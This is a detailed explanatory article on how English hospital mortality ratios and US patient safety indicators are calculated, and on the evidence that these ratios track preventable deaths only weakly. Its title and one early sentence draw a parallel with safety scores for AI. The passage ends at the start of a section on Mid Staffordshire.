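# Hospital mortality ratios and patient safety indicators as safety metrics, and what their failures warn about safety scores for AI

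## How is a hospital's safety score computed from its records?

Hospital mortality ratios and patient safety indicators are statistics that regulators, health services and newspapers use to judge how safe a hospital is. Both come from records that hospitals already keep for administration and billing, so they cost little to produce and cover almost every patient. A standardised mortality ratio compares the number of patients who died at a hospital with the number that a statistical model predicts for patients of similar age and health. A patient safety indicator counts apparent complications of care, such as a blood clot after an operation, by searching for them in billing codes. English newspapers have printed mortality ratios for named hospitals since 2001. The US government publishes a composite of the safety indicators and uses it when setting hospital payments.

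Doctors, statisticians and officials have long disputed how well these numbers track the quality of care. A similar, newer dispute exists in AI, where developers and outside assessors also condense many tests and incident counts into one statement about how safe a system is.

### Where the English ratio came from

The English measure grew out of a scandal over children's heart surgery. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, far more children died around the time of their operations than at comparable units, and a public inquiry concluded in 2001 that nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring outcomes. Jarman (2013) reports in *Quality of care and patient safety in the UK* that the unit's adjusted death rate fell from 29% to 3% within three years after the hospital acted on an outside investigation.

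Brian Jarman, a general practitioner and professor at Imperial College London who sat on the Bristol panel, already had a tool that might have raised the alarm sooner. He had been receiving national hospital data since 1987/88 for work on how to share money among hospitals, and that work led to a measure of hospital deaths adjusted for the kind of patient treated. He and his colleagues published it in the *British Medical Journal* in June 1999. The Health Secretary refused his request to print the results with the hospitals' names. This history appears in the report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), which examined why the authorities had missed years of appalling care at a hospital in Stafford.

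Two journalists then raised the matter with an adviser to the next Health Secretary, and permission came in September 2000. Dr Foster, a company set up to exploit Jarman's work, published its first *Good Hospital Guide* in 2001, which reported the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR).

### From a patient's notes to a risk of death

In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman comes to an emergency department in January with a fever and a bad cough. She also has heart failure and diabetes. An X-ray shows pneumonia, and she spends nine days in hospital under two consultants before going home.

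Her notes consist of free text, test results and drug charts, which can't be used directly in national statistics. A clinical coder on the hospital's staff reads them and gives each condition its code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). Her primary diagnosis is pneumonia without a known organism (J18.9), and her secondary diagnoses are heart failure (I50.0) and diabetes (E11.9). The hospital sends these codes to a national database with her age, her sex, the date and the fact that she arrived as an emergency.

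Analysts then place her in a diagnosis group. ICD-10 has thousands of codes, too many to model one by one, so analysts merge them into broader groups, and J18.9 falls into the pneumonia group. A stay can contain several "episodes", each a period under one consultant, and their diagnoses may differ. For the HSMR, Jarman's unit at Imperial used the first diagnosis that was not vague.

The HSMR used 56 such groups, which between them are said to account for about 80% of hospital deaths. Each had its own statistical model, a logistic regression, which turns a list of patient features into a probability:

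*ln (p / (1 − p)) = constant + age term + sex term + admission term + other-illness term + …*

Here *p* is the patient's risk of death. The analysts estimate each term by finding the values that best fit who lived and who died across all English hospitals. Suppose the terms for this patient add up to −1.1. Then *p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.1), or about 0.25, which means that about 25 of every hundred patients in England with a record like hers died.

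That calculation deliberately leaves out how her own hospital treated her. Case-mix adjustment corrects for differences in how old or ill hospitals' patients are, and it is meant to use only patients' characteristics on arrival. Without it, a hospital in a retirement town would look more dangerous than one in a university city. In 2005/06, crude death rates ranged from about 1.5% of admissions at some NHS trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, to about 3% at others. Differences between patients could account for much of that range.

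The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry lists the features that went into the HSMR: age, ethnicity, the source and type of admission, the deprivation of the patient's home area, the period of admission and the other illnesses on the record. Whether the patient had received palliative care (care to relieve suffering near the end of life) was added in 2007. The model takes all of these from the record, so the predicted risk depends on what the coder wrote down.

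### From risks to a ratio

A hospital's expected deaths are the sum of its patients' predicted risks. The 82-year-old adds 0.25 to the total, and a healthy man of 30 with a chest infection might add 0.002. Four patients with a risk of 0.25 each add up to one expected death, regardless of which of them live or die. Because the total is a sum of probabilities, it is usually a fraction before rounding and does not correspond to a list of particular people.

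The ratio itself is simple:

*Standardised mortality ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100*

A value of 100 matches the reference average. Above 100, more patients died than the model predicts, and below 100, fewer.

In the financial year 2005/06, Mid Staffordshire, the trust whose failures the Inquiry investigated, had 14,073 admissions in the HSMR's diagnosis groups. Of these patients, 878 died in hospital, compared with 707 expected deaths. Dividing 878 by 707 and multiplying by 100 gives an HSMR of 124, meaning deaths were 24% higher than expected. The crude death rate in these groups was 6.2%, three times the national figure for all admissions, because the HSMR concentrates on the conditions that cause most deaths.

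The difference of 171 between the two totals is called excess deaths, which is easily misread as the number of people who died through poor care. Jarman told the Inquiry that no one could work out the number of avoidable deaths without an expert review of all the case notes, and that the statistics could only be signposts to areas for further inquiry.

The number of expected deaths can also change afterwards. Jarman later gave the Inquiry an updated table that listed 879 observed deaths, 749 expected deaths and an HSMR of 117 for the same year. Observed deaths had risen by one and expected deaths by 42. Dr Foster Intelligence, the commercial arm that published the ratios, also rebased them before each annual guide, resetting 100 to the latest national average. A hospital's ratio therefore rises if its own death rate stays the same while other hospitals' rates fall.

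### How far from 100 is too far?

Even an average hospital will rarely score exactly 100, because the number of deaths varies by chance. Statisticians use a funnel plot to distinguish this variation from real differences. Each hospital is a dot, with its expected deaths on the horizontal axis and its ratio on the vertical. A horizontal line marks 100, and the curved control limits above and below it narrow from left to right because chance affects the ratio less when more deaths are expected.

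If deaths vary only by chance, the standard deviation of an average hospital's ratio is commonly approximated as 100 divided by the square root of its expected deaths. With 707 expected deaths, that is 3.8 points. The 95% limits lie 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, at roughly 93 and 107, and the 99.8% limits lie 3.09 away, at roughly 88 and 112. Mid Staffordshire's ratio of 124 is outside both. A small hospital with 100 expected deaths has wider limits, about 80 to 120 at 95% and 69 to 131 at 99.8%, so a ratio of 124 would be outside only the 95% limits.

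A hospital whose ratio falls outside the limits is an outlier. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms. Chance alone would put one average hospital in twenty outside the 95% limits, and one in five hundred outside the 99.8% limits. Dr Foster Intelligence used 99.8% limits for the ratios it published and 95% limits for the monitoring tool it sold to hospitals, where early warning justified some unnecessary checks.

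### The official ratio

After a national review of the HSMR, the Department of Health commissioned its own measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), first published in autumn 2011. The SHMI uses the same formula and the same kind of model as the HSMR. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012) describes how it was built and the main difference, which is that the SHMI covers all admissions and counts deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge.

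If the 82-year-old goes home and dies there twelve days later, the HSMR counts her as a survivor and the SHMI counts her as a death. If another hospital treats her in the meantime, the SHMI attributes her death to the last non-specialist acute trust that treated her, according to *SHMI is a good starting point*, by the analytics company CHKS.

The other large difference between the HSMR and the SHMI is how they treat palliative care. In the HSMR, a palliative code on the record raised a patient's predicted risk of death, which seems reasonable for someone already dying on arrival. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that the SHMI doesn't make this adjustment because trusts vary considerably in how they record palliative care. Instead, the agency publishes the percentage of patients with a palliative code next to the ratio and leaves readers to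 take it into account. It does the same for deprivation.

The current machinery is larger than the HSMR's. NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026) describes 144 models, one for each diagnosis group, which analysts fit to three years of data. The models adjust for:

- age and gender
- the method and month of admission
- the year
- the Charlson index, a score for other serious illnesses
- birthweight, for the newborn groups only

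Patients whose main diagnosis code is invalid go into a group of their own, with no adjustment for other illnesses.

The c statistic is the usual measure of how well such models distinguish patients who die from those who survive. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In its *Announcement of methodological changes to the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2019), NHS Digital, then the publisher of the measure, treated values under 0.6 as poor and values of 0.7 or more as reasonable. The models for three groups of newborn conditions scored below 0.6 until the analysts added birthweight, which raised all three to 0.7 or higher.

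NHS England puts each trust in one of three SHMI bands: higher than expected, as expected, or lower than expected. It does not rank trusts by their SHMI values, which its guidance, *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, calls inappropriate. The older *SHMI specification*, from HSCIC, the body that ran the measure at the time, sets the bands with 95% control limits, which it widens for over-dispersion. Over-dispersion means that hospitals differ from one another by more than chance can explain, partly because no model captures every difference between their patients. Without the widening, too many hospitals would fall outside the limits.

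NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), published on 13 August, covers 118 trusts with about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. Eleven trusts fell in the higher band, 99 in the middle and eight in the lower. Five of the eleven had also been in the higher band a year earlier. NHS England describes a high result as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and adds that an ordinary or low result does not prove good care.

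The HSMR changed too, when its then owner, Telstra Health UK, replaced it with HSMR+ in September 2024. Barclay (2024), the company's head of statistics, explains that the new model no longer adjusts for palliative care, adds a frailty index and replaces the 17-condition Charlson index with one that covers 32 conditions. In a sponsored article in the *Health Service Journal*, Telstra Health UK reports that it also cut the number of diagnosis groups from 56 to 41, added a group for viral infections, including Covid-19, and now uses 95% limits. The new method moved nearly a third of trusts into a different band for 2022–23.

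### Patient safety indicators

Most harm in hospitals is not fatal. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains patient safety indicators (PSIs) meant to detect some of this harm. A PSI is a rule that a computer can apply to billing records. Its denominator is the number of patients who could have suffered a particular harm, and its numerator is the number of those patients whose billing codes show it. The rule excludes patients whose codes would be misleading.

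PSI 12 covers two kinds of blood clot around surgery, deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg) and pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lungs). A 2015 edition of AHRQ's specification defines its basic form as the number of patients with such a clot as a secondary diagnosis per 1,000 surgical discharges of people aged 18 or over. The clot has to be secondary because a patient with a clot as the main diagnosis probably came to hospital because of it. The rule also excludes patients whose clot was present on admission, which American coders record with a flag on each diagnosis.

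The remaining exclusions, in AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025), mostly follow from the same wish to count only clots that better care around the operation might have prevented:

- Patients who had a procedure to block or clear a clot on or before the day of their first operation, or as their only operation. The clot probably came first.
- Patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs.
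- Patients who arrived with an acute brain or spinal injury. Doctors often cannot safely give them drugs that thin the blood.
- Patients whose first operation took place ten days or more after admission.
- Obstetric patients.

Suppose a hospital discharges 5,200 adult surgical patients in a year and 200 meet an exclusion. Twenty of the other 5,000 have a qualifying clot code, so the observed rate is 4 per 1,000. A man whose leg swells four days after a hip replacement, and whose scan shows a clot in the thigh, is one of the twenty. A woman who arrives with the same clot and then has an operation is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator.

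As with mortality, AHRQ compares the observed number with an expected one. If the model predicts 16 clots among these 5,000 patients, the observed-to-expected ratio is 20 / 16 = 1.25. AHRQ doesn't multiply by 100, so the average is 1. Complications like these are rare, so a few more or fewer cases can change the ratio a lot. AHRQ therefore smooths the ratio by moving it towards the average, and moves it further when the hospital's own data are less reliable. With a reliability of 0.6, for instance, the smoothed ratio is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.15.

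### Ten indicators in one number

PSI-90 is a weighted average of ten of these smoothed ratios. According to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) Patient Safety and Adverse Events Composite* (2025), each indicator's component weight is its volume weight multiplied by its harm weight, rescaled so that the ten component weights add up to 1. The volume weight is the indicator's share of all the events that the ten indicators count nationally, from hospital data for 2020 to 2022. The harm weight estimates how much extra harm, such as a later death or readmission, follows from one such event, and accounts for how bad that harm is from the patient's point of view. AHRQ calculated the harm weights from Medicare claims for 2012 and 2013.

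| Indicator | Harm weight | Volume weight | Component weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 03 Pressure ulcer | 0.3080 | 0.1429 | 0.2186 |
| PSI 11 Respiratory failure after surgery | 0.2219 | 0.1952 | 0.2152 |
| PSI 13 Sepsis after surgery | 0.3102 | 0.1243 | 0.1915 |
| PSI 12 Clot around surgery | 0.1557 | 0.2083 | 0.1611 |
| PSI 10 Kidney injury needing dialysis after surgery | 0.3584 | 0.0285 | 0.0507 |
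| PSI 08 Fracture from a fall in hospital | 0.1440 | 0.0708 | 0.0506 |
| PSI 06 Collapsed lung caused by care | 0.1381 | 0.0513 | 0.0352 |
| PSI 09 Bleeding after surgery | 0.0570 | 0.1192 | 0.0338 |
| PSI 15 Accidental puncture or cut in the abdomen or pelvis | 0.1474 | 0.0359 | 0.0263 |
| PSI 14 Surgical wound reopening | 0.1441 | 0.0237 | 0.0169 |

The product for clots is 0.1557 × 0.2083 = 0.0324. The ten products add up to 0.2013, so clots make up 16.1% of the total weight. Four indicators (pressure ulcers, respiratory failure, sepsis and clots) together make up 79%. Kidney injury needing dialysis has the highest harm weight, but it is so rare that it makes up only 5%.

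If the hospital with the smoothed clot ratio of 1.15 is exactly average on the other nine indicators, its PSI-90 is 1 + 0.1611 × 0.15, or 1.02. With everything else average, a smoothed ratio of 2 for dialysis would give 1.05, and so would a smoothed ratio of 1.23 for pressure ulcers.

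## Do hospitals with high mortality ratios have more preventable deaths?

A mortality ratio counts preventable and unpreventable deaths alike. A high ratio may come from poor care, chance or patients who were sicker than their records showed, and the calculation doesn't separate these causes. Anyone who uses the ratio to measure safety therefore assumes that hospitals with higher ratios also have more deaths that better care would probably have prevented.

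To test that assumption, doctors have to read dead patients' notes and judge which deaths were preventable, at enough hospitals to see whether preventable deaths rise with the ratio. English newspapers had been printing ratios for more than a decade before anyone did this on a large scale. In 2013 Bruce Keogh, the NHS's national medical director, reviewed 14 trusts with persistently high ratios, and one of his main recommendations was to carry out such a study. According to *The death of death rates?* (Doran, Bloor and Maynard, 2015), a strong link would have let administrators use mortality data as a smoke alarm for the whole health service.

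### Reading 3,400 sets of notes

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) covers deaths at 34 of England's 141 acute trusts. The researchers ranked all 141 by HSMR and drew a random sample from across the range, balanced for size, location and teaching status. Ten trusts supplied deaths from 2009 and 24 supplied deaths from 2012/13. Trained staff picked 100 deaths at random from each trust, excluding children and obstetric and psychiatric patients. They could not find 5.3% of the records they looked for, and replaced those with the records of other randomly chosen patients.

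Sixty-seven doctors with long experience as generalists read the notes, none of them previously connected with the trust they were reviewing. For each death, the reviewer first asked whether a problem in care had contributed to it, which could be something staff did, something they failed to do, or an unexpected complication. This wide definition captures the many failures that build up over days without any single event that staff would report as an error. In the first ten trusts, three-quarters of the problems were omissions, according to Hogan's thesis, *The Scale and Scope of Preventable Hospital Deaths*.

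A death can involve a problem in care without being preventable. A patient may have a fatal brain bleed after doctors correctly give a clot-dissolving drug for a heart attack. Another may receive poor care but be so ill that good care would not have saved him. So when reviewers found a problem, they also graded how likely it was that the patient could have survived. They discussed every death they thought at all avoidable with an expert reviewer.

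| Reviewers' grade | Deaths | Share of all 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2: slight evidence of avoidability | 115 | 3.4% |
| 3: possibly avoidable, less than 50-50 | 101 | 3.0% |
| 4: probably avoidable, more than 50-50 | 74 | 2.2% |
| 5: strong evidence of avoidability | 45 | 1.3% |
| 6: definitely avoidable | 4 | 0.1% |

Hogan and colleagues counted grades 4 to 6 as preventable, which gave 123 deaths, or 3.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 4.3%). A lower cutoff would raise the figure substantially, to 6.6% if grade 3 were included and to 10% if every death with even slight evidence of preventability were counted.

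Reviewers judged 5.2% of the 2009 deaths preventable, and 3.0% of the later ones. The researchers are reluctant to call this an improvement in care. Reviewers in the second round recorded more serious illness (11.4% of patients had cancer that had spread, up from 6.0%), which probably made them less inclined to think a patient could have lived. They could also find orders not to resuscitate more easily in the notes, they answered a slightly reworded question, and they may have become warier of criticising colleagues.

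Studies usually find that few hospital deaths are preventable. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) collected 23 studies in which clinicians reviewed case notes, and the middle half of the estimates published since 2008 ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the belief that many hospital deaths are preventable, which *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) gives as the reason American quality measures and payment use death rates.

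### How much does the preventable share rise with the ratio?

Hogan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the preventable share of deaths and the mortality ratios at the 34 trusts. Trusts with an HSMR 10 points higher had a preventable share 0.3 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7. For the SHMI, the difference was also 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.0. Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain both differences.

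This slope is far smaller than it would be if every death above the expected number were preventable. An average hospital with 100 deaths has 3.6 preventable ones. A similar hospital with a ratio of 110 would then have 13.6 among its 110 deaths, or 12.4%. The slope would be 8.8 percentage points for a 10-point rise in the ratio, about twelve times the upper end of the HSMR interval.

At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives the hospital with a ratio of 110 a preventable share of 4.3%, or 4.7 deaths, compared with 3.6 at the average hospital. About one of its ten extra deaths was therefore preventable. Even if the preventable share didn't rise with the ratio, the hospital would have 4.0 preventable deaths, because the same share would apply to more deaths. On this evidence, hospitals with high mortality ratios may have slightly more preventable deaths, but counting every excess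 death as preventable would overstate the number of preventable ones at least about ninefold.

The study may have been too small to detect a real link between the ratio and preventable deaths. Hogan and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.4 points, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. They also define a clinically important link inconsistently, setting the threshold at a coefficient of 0.5 but explaining it as a rise of one percentage point. The confidence interval for the HSMR excludes a slope of 1 but not one of 0.5, so they slightly overstate their results when they claim that a larger study would be unlikely to find a clinically important link.

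What the reviewers knew may also have made the link look stronger than it is. Nobody told them the trusts' mortality ratios, but they could have looked them up, and they may have known the trusts' reputations. Reviewers in the second round also knew the study was about the link with mortality ratios. Hogan and colleagues suggest this may be why a weak positive link appeared in 2012/13 but not in 2009.

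Using a broader definition of preventable death changes the result little. Including deaths with only slight evidence of avoidability raised the slopes to 0.6 for the HSMR and 0.7 for the SHMI, but it also widened the intervals (−0.2 to 1.5 and −0.7 to 2.0). Some of the rise is automatic, because the broader definition counts nearly three times as many deaths.

An earlier analysis of the ten trusts from 2009 found a correlation of −0.01 between the preventable share and the HSMR, but with so few hospitals the interval was wide, from −0.64 to 0.62. Hogan's thesis reports that the preventable share from the same reviews had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate of bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. This was one of eight safety measures she tested, and if none of them were related to the preventable share, at least one result this unlikely would still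 turn up about 15% of the time. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that case review picks up real differences between hospitals.

### An American study that did find a difference

The best direct evidence for the ratio is much older. In *Hospital inpatient mortality. Is it a predictor of quality?* (1987), Dubois, Rogers and Moxley studied 12 American hospitals whose death rates were well above or well below what a model predicted. They reviewed the records of 378 patients with a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia. For a standard group of these patients, they projected that 5.7% would die preventable deaths at the high-mortality hospitals and 3.2% at the low-mortality ones, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

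This is a real difference, and the choice of hospitals and patients helps to explain it. Dubois and colleagues compared only hospitals at the extremes of mortality, where any link is easiest to see. They also chose conditions that kill many patients, and Manaseki-Holland and colleagues put the preventable share of deaths in Dubois's study at 14%, about four times the English figure. The high-mortality hospitals also had sicker patients, and Dubois and colleagues wanted confirmation before anyone used such models to screen hospitals.

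### What happens when preventable deaths double

This weak link is expected when few deaths are preventable. A hospital with 1,000 expected deaths and 1,000 actual deaths, 36 of them preventable, has a ratio of 100. If its care worsened so much that preventable deaths doubled, it would have 1,036 deaths and a ratio of 103.6.

By chance alone, the ratio of an average hospital this size falls between about 94 and 106 in 95% of years, and between about 90 and 110 in 99.8% of years. The extra 36 deaths would not stand out on a funnel plot. Eliminating every preventable death would not stand out either, because the ratio would fall only to 96.4. Preventable deaths would have to rise from 36 to about 134, nearly fourfold, before the ratio reached the upper 99.8% limit.

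A hospital with 1,000 expected deaths and a ratio of 127 has 1,270 actual deaths. If poor care explained all 270 of the extra deaths, the hospital would have 306 preventable deaths, or about a quarter of its total. Among the ten English trusts from 2009, the preventable share ran from 3% to 8%. A doctor who reviewed the notes of 100 patients who died at this hospital should find about 24 preventable deaths, compared with three or four elsewhere, a difference that even a careless review would catch. So either such a hospital is unlike any that reviewers have described, or something other than poor care explains much of its ratio.

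More data would reduce the effect of chance on a hospital's ratio. A doubling of preventable deaths would push the ratio past the 95% limit at a hospital with about 3,000 expected deaths, and past the 99.8% limit at one with about 7,400. The average trust in the latest SHMI figures has about 2,400 deaths a year, so three years of data would come close to the 99.8% limit. But a hospital whose patients are sicker than their records show will have the same misleading ratio every year, and pooling the years only makes the error look more certain.

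### Why adjustment doesn't isolate poor care

Mortality ratios are usually defended on the grounds that the statistical model adjusts for how sick each hospital's patients are. Lilford and Pronovost (2010) call this naive in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*. They describe preventable deaths as a weak signal in a great deal of noise, and argue that adjustment can't filter out the noise.

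A model can adjust only for what someone has measured accurately. Hospital records give the diagnosis but usually leave out how severe it was, so a patient with a mild stroke and one who arrives unconscious may have the same code. *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios* found 23 outliers among stroke services when it adjusted only for patients' other illnesses. When it also adjusted for the severity of the stroke, 17 of the 23 remained outliers. Of the five services that had first looked worse than expected, only three still did, so the simpler model was useful but wrongly marked two services as worse than expected.

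The other reason is what Lilford and Pronovost call the constant risk fallacy. A model assigns each risk factor one average effect for the whole country. If a factor is more dangerous in some places than in others, adjusting for it can increase bias instead of reducing it.

They use diabetes as an example, comparing Glasgow with Four Oaks, a well-off part of the Birmingham area. Suppose 8% of diabetic patients in some group die nationally, but diabetes tends to be more advanced in Glasgow, so with identical care 10% die there and 6% die in Four Oaks. If each hospital treats 1,000 such patients, both have 80 expected deaths, but Glasgow has 100 actual deaths and a ratio of 125, while Four Oaks has 60 and a ratio of 75. The more diabetic patients Glasgow treats, the more this error distorts its overall ratio.

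Lilford and Pronovost also doubt that care could differ enough between hospitals to explain their mortality ratios, which vary by about 60% across the UK. They cite Mant and Hicks, who calculated that differences in heart attack care would explain only half of the variation in deaths even if some hospitals gave none of the recommended treatments and others gave all of them. Real hospitals are much more alike than that. Lilford and Pronovost also make their own estimate from a well-known Harvard study, in which 0.25% of hospital admissions ended in a preventable death. If about 5% of admissions end in death, one death in 20 is preventable, which is close to what Hogan and colleagues later found in England.

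They also argue that care varies more within hospitals than between them, and that a hospital that does well on one standard of care often does badly on another. The failure at Bristol was in children's heart surgery. In a large hospital, deaths in one such unit are a tiny part of the total, so the hospital-wide ratio can be ordinary even when the unit is dangerous.

This last argument is the most open to dispute. It supports the view that a normal ratio is poor reassurance, but it doesn't show that whole hospitals never fail, and the evidence from Stafford includes failures on several wards at once. The statistical points are stronger. They show that a hospital can have a high ratio without poor care, and that nobody can tell from the ratio whether care is poor, though a high ratio may sometimes reflect it.

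Patients who come to hospital to die add to the noise in mortality ratios. *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial published with Lilford and Pronovost's article, points out that hospitals have become a place for people to die because other kinds of care are lacking. Where a town has a hospice with available beds, some of these patients die there instead, so a ratio that counts only deaths in hospital falls even though treatment on the wards is the same.

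### How strong could the link be?

Girling, Lilford and colleagues put numbers on the signal and the noise in 2012, with a model that Lilford described in the University of Birmingham's announcement as a reality check on risk adjustment. They asked what share of the variation in ratios between hospitals could come from preventable deaths at best. The calculation needs four numbers:

- the average share of deaths that are preventable, which they put at 6%, from a study of American veterans' hospitals
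- how much the preventable death rate varies between hospitals, which they put at 0.4 (a standard deviation equal to 40% of the average)
- how much the overall death rate varies between hospitals, which they put at 0.2
- the share of that overall variation that risk adjustment removes, which they put at 80%, from work on the SHMI

Set the average death rate to 1. Preventable deaths then average 0.06 and have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024, so their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.000576. The variance of the overall death rate is 0.2² = 0.04. Risk adjustment removes 80% of it and leaves 0.008. The ceiling is the first variance divided by what is left:

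*Largest share due to preventable deaths = 0.000576 ÷ 0.008 = 0.072*

So preventable deaths can account for at most about 7% of the variation in mortality ratios. A slightly different assumption about how death rates vary gives 7.9%, and Girling and colleagues state the limit as 8%.

They then treated the ratio as a medical test. Suppose the test flags the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, in order to find the 2.5% with the most preventable deaths. At most 9% of the flagged hospitals would be correctly identified, compared with 2.5% if hospitals were picked at random. The test would also miss at least ten of every eleven hospitals with the most preventable deaths.

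The result depends mainly on the share of deaths that are preventable, which is squared in the calculation. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the ceiling would be 45% and about 30% of the alarms would be right. With the 3.6% that Hogan and colleagues found, the ceiling drops to 2.6%. A link that weak would be too small to detect in a sample of 34 trusts, so the flat line in the English study is not surprising. The effect of the preventable share also helps explain the American result from 1987, where the share was 14%.

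*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, a study of an Ottawa hospital, applied the same reasoning to the Canadian HSMR. Its reviewers classed 8.4% of deaths as possibly preventable, and the authors thought only some of those patients would have lived with error-free care. Since the true share of preventable deaths was far below 15%, they doubted that the HSMR was a useful measure.

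The model's weakest input is the variation in preventable death rates between hospitals. Girling and colleagues found no direct estimate of it and based theirs on Dutch data on preventable complications. Seven years later, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues still found no study that had estimated it. A value of 0.4 for this variation means that the preventable death rate is four times as high near the top of the range as near the bottom. For 30% of alarms to be right without a larger preventable share, the value would have to be 1.0, and the worst of 20 hospitals would typically have more than 15 times the preventable death rate of the best. That seems very unlikely within one health service.

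Better risk adjustment is more promising. If the model removed 95% of the variation instead of 80%, the ceiling would rise fourfold, to 29% with the original numbers and about 10% with the English share. Even then, most of a hospital's deviation from 100 would be unrelated to preventable deaths.

### Four methods, one set of patients

If the variation left after adjustment mostly reflected quality, different adjustment methods should agree on which hospitals are bad. Massachusetts wanted a mortality measure for its public report cards, and in 2008 it hired David Shahian, Lisa Iezzoni and Sharon-Lise Normand of Harvard Medical School to compare four companies' methods. They reported the results in *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (2010). Each company received the same records of 2,528,624 hospital stays from October 2004 to September 2007 and calculated ratios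 with its own method.

The companies counted different patients. One method included 95% of stays and another only 28%. Statewide, 2.1% of stays ended in death, but the rates were 4.0% and 5.9% among the patients that two of the methods selected. The methods also disagreed about individual patients' risk. The correlation between two methods' estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

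The methods also gave conflicting results for individual hospitals. For 2006, one method rated 28 hospitals as having higher-than-expected mortality, but 12 of those had lower-than-expected mortality according to at least one other method. Both ratings might be fair for the patients each method counted, but a report card would have applied one of them to the whole hospital, and which one would have depended on which company won the contract.

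Shahian and colleagues considered three explanations: the companies had no common rules about which patients to include, they used different statistical methods, or hospital-wide mortality is not closely related to quality. A smaller study, *Effect of choice of estimation method on inter-hospital mortality rate comparisons* (2010), applied six statistical techniques to the same 17 hospitals, and the results agreed closely. The choice of equation therefore seems to matter less than which patients are included and what data about them the model uses. Something similar but milder happened in England, where the move to HSMR+ put nearly a third of trusts in a different band.

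Iezzoni acknowledged in Harvard Medical School's account of the work that nobody had an objective measure of hospital quality to check the four methods against. The researchers therefore could not tell which method was best, or whether any of them was good. Even if the four had agreed, they could all have made the same mistake. But the researchers told the state that they couldn't recommend any of them, and Normand said that the results called into question the whole idea of measuring hospital-wide mortality. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) later described hospital-wide mortality as problematic for public reporting, largely because hospitals differ so much in the conditions they treat, the number of patients they have and how ill those patients are.

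### Could unreliable reviewers be hiding a real link?

Defenders of the ratio can point out that the case against it relies heavily on doctors' judgements about which deaths were preventable, and that doctors often disagree about this. In the English study, second reviewers read a random 486 of the cases. Their agreement with the first reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.45, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. At that level, when one reviewer calls a death preventable, another will agree slightly less than half the time. The studies that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues collected had kappas for preventable deaths between 0.10 and 0.50. They calculated that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before it could safely base a serious decision on them.

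The objection is fair, since each trust's share came from only 100 deaths. By luck alone, a trust with an average standard of care might have had no preventable deaths among them or as many as seven. But Hogan and colleagues point out that random error in the preventable share makes the slope less certain without making it flatter on average. They report slopes because random error does shrink a correlation. The width of their interval already reflects the effect of luck.

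Missed cases give the defence some support, because they could make the slope too flat. If reviewers overlook half of all preventable deaths at every hospital, the difference they find between any two hospitals will also be half the true difference.

Agreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many preventable deaths they miss. Suppose they disagree only when one of them misses a preventable death, and that they miss cases independently. A kappa of 0.45 then means that each reviewer catches about 47% of preventable deaths. The true preventable share would be 7.7% instead of 3.6%, and the top of the interval for the HSMR slope would rise from 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points per 10-point increase in the ratio. At the lowest plausible kappa, 0.24, each reviewer catches only 27%, so the true share would be about 13% and the slope could be as high as 2.6. If every extra death were preventable,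 the slope would be about 8. Assumptions that strongly favour the ratio therefore allow for a real link, but at a hospital with a ratio of 110, at most about four of the ten extra deaths per 100 expected would be preventable.

This calculation can't account for information missing from the notes that both reviewers read. If nurses never recorded that a patient went without fluids for two days, both reviewers will miss it, and so would any extra reviewers. Badly run wards may well keep worse notes, in which case reviewers would miss more preventable deaths at exactly the hospitals that have the most. This is the best argument left for the ratio, but no one has shown that it happened in the English sample, and it would have to have happened on a very large scale to hide a strong link.

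But if case review is too unreliable to test the ratio, it is also too unreliable to support it. The only direct evidence connecting high ratios with preventable deaths would then be the American study, whose reviewers agreed even less often (kappas of 0.2 to 0.4). Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate that telling hospitals apart reliably could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital, two to three times as many as Hogan and colleagues had. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) opposed a government plan to rank hospitals by case review instead, partly because preventable deaths are hard to identify.

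## What part did the mortality ratio play at Mid Staffordshire?

Managers can't tell from a high mortality ratio alone whether their hospital's care is poor, so they have to examine the care. In April 2007 the managers of the trust that ran Stafford's hospital learned that their ratio was among the highest in England, but they examined the coding instead of the care. A year later, receptionists with no clinical training were still assessing patients who arrived at the emergency department.

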